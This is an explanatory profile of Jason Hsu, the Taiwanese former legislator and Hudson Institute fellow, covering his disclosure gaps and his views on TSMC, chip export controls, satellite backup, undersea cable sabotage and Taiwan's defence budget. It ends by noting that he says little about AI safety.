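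In Hsu's defence, the Hudson Institute listed the Liquid AI post in his biography while he was a visiting fellow, and the Milken Institute printed both titles under his name. Advising a company also teaches a policy writer things about the technology that he could not learn from reading. Since his years in parliament, long before he advised Liquid AI, Hsu had argued for letting firms test products before full regulation, which suggests that the company did not shape his basic outlook.

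Hudson's current biography of Hsu now discloses less, omitting Liquid AI and naming no other company. He may have left Liquid AI, but no public notice gives an end date. A second version of his profile in The Org lists him as an advisory board member and a senior fellow at Hudson, but does not name the company he advises. It may be RunSafe, since the directory's other profile put him on that firm's board while he was a visiting fellow. If he still had the seat in December 2025, it would have been relevant to the audience for his panel on joint weapons production, since RunSafe sells to that industry. Sitting on an advisory board is ordinary and lawful, and the directory is a weak source, but readers cannot tell from what Hudson publishes whether he still had the seat.

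His testimony leaves the same gap. Hsu (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, told the members that the views were his own and gave his position at Hudson, but did not mention any company he was advising or had advised. The biography that the commission published with it does not mention any either. Among other things, he asked Congress to help Taiwan work with two satellite operators, OneWeb and Amazon's Project Kuiper. Nothing on record connects him with either, and Taiwan had already turned to both for backup communications, which is a plain public reason to recommend them. His statement that the views are his own separates them from Hudson's, but does not show whether anyone else was paying him. A dated list of his outside roles on Hudson's website would answer that.

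## His arguments on chips, Taiwan's defence and AI

Since 2022 Hsu has written mainly about how Taiwan can deter a Chinese attack and survive a blockade. He began with the island's chip industry, then turned to its communications and defence budget. AI appears in most of this work, but usually as part of the rivalry between the United States and China.

### TSMC and the silicon shield

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes chips that other firms, including Apple and Nvidia, design. In a December 2022 article that the Taipei Times (2022) reprinted from Project Syndicate, Hsu wrote that Taiwan produced 65 percent of the world's semiconductors and more than 90 percent of the most advanced ones. The 65 percent figure fits contract chipmaking better than the whole industry, since companies such as Samsung and Intel make many chips in their own plants. The second figure matters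 more to his argument because a country that cannot buy TSMC's most advanced chips cannot develop the technologies that need them.

Hsu's argument rests on the "silicon shield", the idea that China will not attack an island whose chips it needs. He wrote that China could not simply capture the industry, citing a statement by Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, that a war would destroy the plants or leave them unusable. The United States depends on the same chips, which gives it a reason to protect Taiwan.

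TSMC had just announced a US$40 billion investment in Arizona. Hsu thought some building abroad was understandable after China's military exercises that August, but that too much would lose Taiwan the protection its chip industry gives it. He advised the company to pace its foreign expansion, accept some losses in its Chinese business and keep its most advanced chips in Taiwan. He also warned Washington that if export controls cut China off from advanced chips entirely, China might have nothing to lose by invading.

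### Bringing production to America

Hsu took a harder line in April 2023, arguing in the Taipei Times with Chang-Tai Hsieh, an economist at the University of Chicago, that American efforts to bring chipmaking home endangered Taiwan. They criticised the CHIPS and Science Act, a US$280 billion law that supports domestic production. Chips cost more to make in Arizona, so TSMC would have to raise its prices or accept lower profits, and would have less money for the research that keeps it ahead.

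Hsieh and Hsu also objected to how American officials defended the policy. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, had called America's reliance on Taiwanese chips "downright scary and untenable". They thought such remarks hurt business confidence in Taiwan and implied that Washington did not see the island as a reliable partner. They asked instead for a free-trade agreement and American help in joining regional trade pacts.

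The case for American plants starts from the same dependence. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, considers it inherently risky to rely on one market for more than 90 percent of such critical components. Hsu's 2022 article supports this view, because if a war would wreck TSMC's Taiwanese plants, only plants elsewhere could keep producing. Stimson shares his dislike of the rhetoric and criticises President Trump's claim that Taiwan "stole" the industry and his officials' demand to move 40 percent of chipmaking to the United States by 2028.

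The economic damage that Hsieh and Hsu feared has not appeared so far. TSMC raised its planned Arizona investment to US$65 billion in 2024 and US$165 billion in 2025, though political pressure may explain part of the increase. At a March 2025 panel, recorded in Hudson Institute's *Building a Sustainable and Successful Semiconductor Ecosystem under the Trump Administration* (2025), TSMC's Peter Cleveland said the first plant had buyers for all its output and a very high yield, meaning that few of its chips were defective. As a company executive speaking in Washington, he had reason to be positive. But TSMC still had 64 percent of the world's contract chipmaking in late 2025, according to an opinion article in the Taipei Times, so it had kept its lead despite the expansion.

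The effect on the shield is harder to judge. TSMC plans six more chip plants in Arizona, two advanced packaging plants and a research centre. Packaging combines finished chips into working units, and doing it in Arizona avoids shipping them to Asia. Pollard and Brown (2026) reported in *Taiwan Strikes Deal to Restore Chip Manufacturing to Arizona* that TSMC was starting work on a packaging plant there. Each of these steps reduces American dependence on the island, as Hsu feared.

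However, TSMC's best engineers and the research on its most advanced process remain in Taiwan, according to the same opinion article. David Feith, a Hudson colleague of Hsu's and a former White House official, told a Taipei forum in June 2026 that Arizona's output would not end America's need for Taiwan, the Taipei Times reported. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* suggests that closer business ties could even strengthen the shield. Under a trade agreement signed in January 2026, Taiwanese companies promised to invest US$250 billion in American chip and AI industries, and their government offered another US$250 billion in credit.

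Other critics think Taiwan has relied on the shield too much. Defense Priorities' *Semiconductors are not a reason to defend Taiwan* (2024) argues that belief in the shield probably helped keep Taiwan's defence spending low.

### How his view of the plants changed

Hsu had argued a year earlier that the American chipmaking effort was itself dangerous, but by June 2024 he wanted TSMC's Arizona project to succeed. In *Building a Silicon Consensus between the United States and Its Allies*, Hsu and Reynolds (2024) called TSMC's success in America a "strategic priority" and proposed a visa programme to bring in skilled workers. They warned that delays in Arizona showed Beijing that the American effort was going badly.

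In a Hudson Institute policy memo from spring 2025, *Five Ways to Bolster the US Semiconductor Ecosystem Under the Trump Administration*, Hsu praised the CHIPS Act as a "historic investment". He asked Congress to renew its tax credit and extend it to research. He also called for more engineers and technicians, and wanted the administration to loosen environmental permitting, since TSMC's third Arizona plant was still waiting for an air permit. The memo does not mention the silicon shield.

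Hsu ended the memo by suggesting that every policy be judged by whether it would make innovation more or less likely to happen in the United States. Patrick Wilson, a lobbyist for the Taiwanese chip designer MediaTek, had recommended almost the same test at the March 2025 panel, which Hsu moderated. The other speakers came from TSMC and two makers of chipmaking equipment, ASML and Tokyo Electron. People in the industry know its problems well, but their companies benefit from tax credits and lighter permitting, and nobody on the panel represented taxpayers or people living near the plants.

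Hsu did not explain in the memo why he had changed his mind. The first Arizona plant was running by then, so he may have thought it more useful to help the policy work than to oppose it. He was also now writing for an administration that wanted chips made in America.

### Export controls

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. The aims were to hold back Chinese AI and supercomputing and to stop China from making its own advanced chips and equipment, according to *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Washington tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024 and added dozens of Chinese entities to its blacklist in March 2025.

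Hsu and Reynolds supported controls on chipmaking machines but proposed "monitored yet unrestricted" exports of American AI chips to China, which Washington could stop if Beijing crossed agreed red lines. China would then remain dependent on chips it could not make itself, and that dependence would continue to protect Taiwan.

They argued that a complete ban would push China to develop its own chips. They pointed to 2015, when Washington restricted sales of Intel processors to Chinese supercomputer centres. A year later China unveiled the world's fastest supercomputer, built without American chips. They also cited the head of Nvidia, who said the newer restrictions had given his company two dozen new Chinese competitors.

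They also complained that Washington acted alone, and proposed a "technology security alliance" through which Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and others could discuss controls before they took effect. The criticism was only partly fair, because Japan and the Netherlands had adopted their own controls on chipmaking equipment by 2023. An analyst interviewed by War on the Rocks judged that coordination a political success.

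Researchers at CSIS disagree about whether machines and chips should be treated differently. CSIS's *The End of Export Controls* supports Hsu's distinction, finding that equipment controls set China back years while chip controls sped up its efforts to build its own industry. *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* (Reinsch et al., 2024) found that equipment controls also encourage China to build its own tools and buy from third countries. If so, Hsu's policy has the same weakness as the ban he criticised, although advanced chipmaking machines are very hard to copy. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* adds that the controls have limited China's access to equipment but also cost American firms sales that would pay for future research.

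In the 2026 commentary *We Should Starve Adversaries of AI Compute*, Sobolik, another of Hsu's Hudson colleagues, objected more directly to selling chips, arguing that China had already used American ones for military training. Hsu and Reynolds wanted to keep controls on military uses, but the same chip can serve a shopping site or an army, and buyers are difficult to monitor once the chips are inside China. Stopping exports in a crisis would not disable the chips China already had.

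Hsu sided with supporters of controls on chipmaking equipment but with sceptics of controls on chips. In his March 2026 testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, he said that American controls "have constrained China's progress" in advanced semiconductors. That fits his earlier position if the equipment controls were responsible. He did not repeat his call to sell AI chips freely in the testimony or the 2025 memo, so it is unclear whether he still supports it.

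Hsu's next report, *Tools of Leverage: Preserving US and Allied Leadership in Semiconductor Equipment*, written with Heberto Limas-Villers, is about chipmaking equipment. Hudson Institute plans to launch it on 7 December 2026. The announcement, on the page for Hudson's *US-Taiwan AI Cooperation and Challenges* (2025), describes a planned discussion of how China is trying to replace and surpass American toolmakers, but does not give the report's recommendations. Two of the three speakers, Jonathan Hoganson and Paul Treadgold, represented ASML and Tokyo Electron at the 2025 panel. Toolmakers lose Chinese sales under tight export controls, so they have a direct interest in what the report recommends.

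### Satellites as a backup

In September 2023 Hsu and Richard Chen, the retired admiral who joined him at Yale, argued in the Taipei Times that Taiwan needed its own satellite network. *How to keep Taiwan online in war* warned that a blockade could cut the undersea cables linking the island to the world. SpaceX's Starlink had kept Ukraine connected, but Hsu and Chen did not trust its owner, Elon Musk, who had large business interests in China and had suggested that Taiwan become one of its special administrative zones. They estimated that Taiwan needed 120 satellites for uninterrupted backup, and wanted Washington to help develop the technology with money from the CHIPS Act and the defence budget.

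The difficulty is cost. Satellites in low orbit circle the Earth about every 90 minutes, so only a handful of a small fleet would be over Taiwan at any moment, according to Semafor's *Taiwan pursues internet satellite service ahead of potential Chinese invasion*. Taiwan could sell the spare capacity abroad, but would have to compete with much larger companies. Ho Cheng-hui, who heads the civil defence group Kuma Academy, suggested in the Taipei Times that it would be cheaper for Taiwan to buy Starshield, SpaceX's military service, through the US armed forces, as it buys American weapons. Taiwan would then deal with the Pentagon rather than Musk, but would still depend on his company.

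By 2026 Hsu was more cautious about a national network. He told the commission that Taiwan planned to launch six satellites, starting that year, for US$1.23 billion, but would need hundreds for continuous backup. Satellites could replace only a small fraction of the more than 100 terabits per second that cables supplied. He now wanted satellites mainly to serve the government, the armed forces, hospitals and banks, and he wanted Taiwan to use several suppliers as well as its own programme.

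### Undersea cables

Hsu's testimony of 2 March 2026 is his most detailed work on defence. He told the commission that Taiwan has 14 international and 10 domestic cables, which come ashore at about eight stations.

He described several breaks in Taiwan's undersea cables. In February 2023 a Chinese fishing boat and then a Chinese cargo ship cut the two cables to the Matsu Islands within six days, leaving 14,000 residents with slow internet for more than 50 days. The microwave backup carried 2.2 gigabits per second, compared with normal demand of 8 to 9. In January 2025 a Tanzanian-flagged ship with a Chinese crew turned off its tracking system before dragging its anchor across a cable to the United States. The next month a Togo-flagged ship, the *Hongtai 58*, cut a cable to the Penghu Islands. A Taiwanese court sentenced its Chinese captain to three years in prison.

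Hsu argued that these incidents were part of a deliberate Chinese campaign of grey-zone pressure. The court case is good evidence of sabotage by one captain, but the evidence that Beijing ordered the cuts is weaker. Taiwan's communications regulator suspected the two ships in the Matsu case but did not accuse Beijing of a deliberate act, according to AmCham Taiwan's *Boosting Digital Infrastructure Resilience* (2024). The University of Washington's *Building Resilience in Taiwan's Internet Infrastructure from Geopolitical Threats* found no evidence of a government order. It added that Matsu's cables were damaged fairly often, but that both had never been cut at once before.

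Hsu was more careful when the commissioners questioned him. He showed them a map that marked eight of Taiwan's cables as broken and said he did not know whether China, old equipment or the weather was to blame. He also said it was hard to prove that the Chinese military was behind such cuts, according to the transcript from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (2026).

His best-known claim was that China could disconnect most of Taiwan by cutting three groups of cables near the Bashi Channel, south of the island. He put the loss of bandwidth at 99 percent in his written testimony and "up to 95 percent" when he spoke. The written testimony cites an article on the website EditorialGE, but in a mid-2026 article for The Hill, *The Cables Beneath the Strait of Hormuz Are a National Security Test*, Hsu credited "our own modeling" without describing a model. A large loss is plausible,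 since an earthquake in 2006 cut eight of eleven cables off the south-west coast. But other cables land in the north, near New Taipei City, so the exact percentage needs better support.

Hsu's argument about repairs is stronger because it does not depend on who cut the cable. Taiwan has no repair ship, the world has only 23 by his count, and an average repair takes more than 40 days. Workers fixed one damaged cable off Taiwan within two weeks when a Japanese ship was available. Hsu wanted Taiwan to own at least one repair ship within three to five years and to keep 30 to 35 percent of normal data traffic running in an emergency.

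He asked Congress to:

- pass a bill on monitoring, protecting and repairing Taiwan's cables
- pay for a regional surveillance network and more repair ships
- allow sanctions on shipowners and flag registries involved in sabotage
- seek a replacement for the 1884 treaty on undersea cables
- support joint drills with Taiwan's coast guard and naval patrols through the Taiwan Strait

The last request is another change from April 2023, when he and Hsieh criticised visible American gestures, such as Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taipei, as provocations that endangered the island.

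The cable bill already had an amended title, the Critical Undersea Infrastructure Resilience Initiative Act, according to Focus Taiwan's *In U.S., ex-lawmaker highlights threats to Taiwan's undersea cables* (2026). In April, three House members introduced a bill that would give Taiwan real-time intelligence on threats to its cables, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. lawmakers introduce bipartisan bill to protect Taiwan's undersea cables* (2026). In The Hill, Hsu backed a third bill, the Strategic Subsea Cables Act, which would require sanctions on saboteurs. He wrote that he had urged Congress in March to pass it. His written testimony asks for similar powers but does not name the bill. Senators had since added the act's text to the annual defence bill.

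Sanctions still require someone to establish who cut a cable and whether they meant to. Hsu replied in The Hill that better intelligence would identify saboteurs and that the bill would help gather the evidence. That is a reasonable answer for punishing saboteurs after an investigation, but a government may have to react to a cut within hours. Hsu told the commission that in a crisis over Taiwan, cable damage would signal "that escalation has begun". Ge (2026), in *Taiwan's undersea cables are an Indo-Pacific crisis test*, described the danger of assuming this. In April 2026 a wreck moved by bad weather cut a cable near Taiwan's Dongyin Island. During a military crisis, either side could have mistaken that accident for an attack.

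### The defence budget

Hsu ended his spoken statement by saying that Taiwan's parliament must pass the "urgent defense budget" and that national security "cannot be a partisan issue". This appeal, which was not in his written testimony, put pressure on his own party, the KMT. It and the Taiwan People's Party together held a majority and had blocked the government's special defence budget from review ten times by January, Taiwan News reported.

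President Lai Ching-te had proposed the special budget in November 2025. It would provide NT$1.25 trillion (about US$40 billion) over eight years for precision weapons, stronger defences and Taiwan's arms industry. This was separate from the year's regular defence budget of NT$949.5 billion, which would exceed 3 percent of GDP for the first time. Around the time of the hearing, parliament agreed to send the special budget to committee. The Taiwan People's Party had drafted an NT$400 billion alternative, and the KMT was planning its own, according to the Taipei Times.

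The rival drafts suggest that the parties disagreed more about the size and terms of the spending than about whether to buy weapons. There is a fair case for taking time over such a bill, because approving eight years of funding at once leaves parliament with less control over later purchases. Hsu argued that Taiwan had to show it would pay for its own defence before it could ask other countries for help. He did not name an amount or answer the argument about parliamentary control.

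His appeal also fits poorly with his call at Yale to put almost everything into resilience, because the special budget is mostly for weapons. Either he had come to see weapons as more important, or he had exaggerated at Yale to make a point.

### What he has said about AI

In his own writing, Hsu treats AI mostly as a source of national power. Opening the March 2025 panel, he said leadership in technologies from semiconductors to AI would shape world influence alongside military strength. He and Reynolds argued that trade in AI chips would let the United States influence China's peaceful use of technology. In his testimony, he mentioned AI as one reason demand for undersea cables would grow.

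He has said less about how governments should regulate AI. His 2019 bill set general principles, and in his 2025 memo he called for "responsible regulation" of the chip industry but proposed no rules for AI. The memo's question about innovation is a poor guide to safety rules, because a rule that slows innovation can still be worth having if it prevents serious harm.

On disinformation, Hsu told the commission that China uses psychological and media pressure to weaken Taiwan's will to resist. He said cable cuts add to this pressure by suggesting to Taiwanese people that their government cannot protect them. He did not discuss false content made with AI.

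Hudson's events are better evidence of the subjects Hsu follows than of his opinions, since the guests' views are not necessarily his. Hudson's profile page, *Jason Hsu*, lists him as one of three moderators at a November 2026 conference on open AI models, governance and military competition with China. In July he interviewed Nathaniel Moran, a Republican congressman, about a bill to keep Americans' data from foreign adversaries. Hsu may not have taken part in the December 2025 discussion with Ethan Tu, because Hudson's page for it names another speaker and a different moderator but not him.

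Hsu has said little about the risks of advanced AI itself. His testimony, the 2025 memo and his articles on chips do not cover whether people could lose control of such systems, or alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably do what its developers intend. The omission matters most for his 2024 proposal to sell AI chips to China, because more chips would let more developers train powerful systems. He and Reynolds considered the military and commercial effects of those sales, but not whether the resulting systems might be unsafe.
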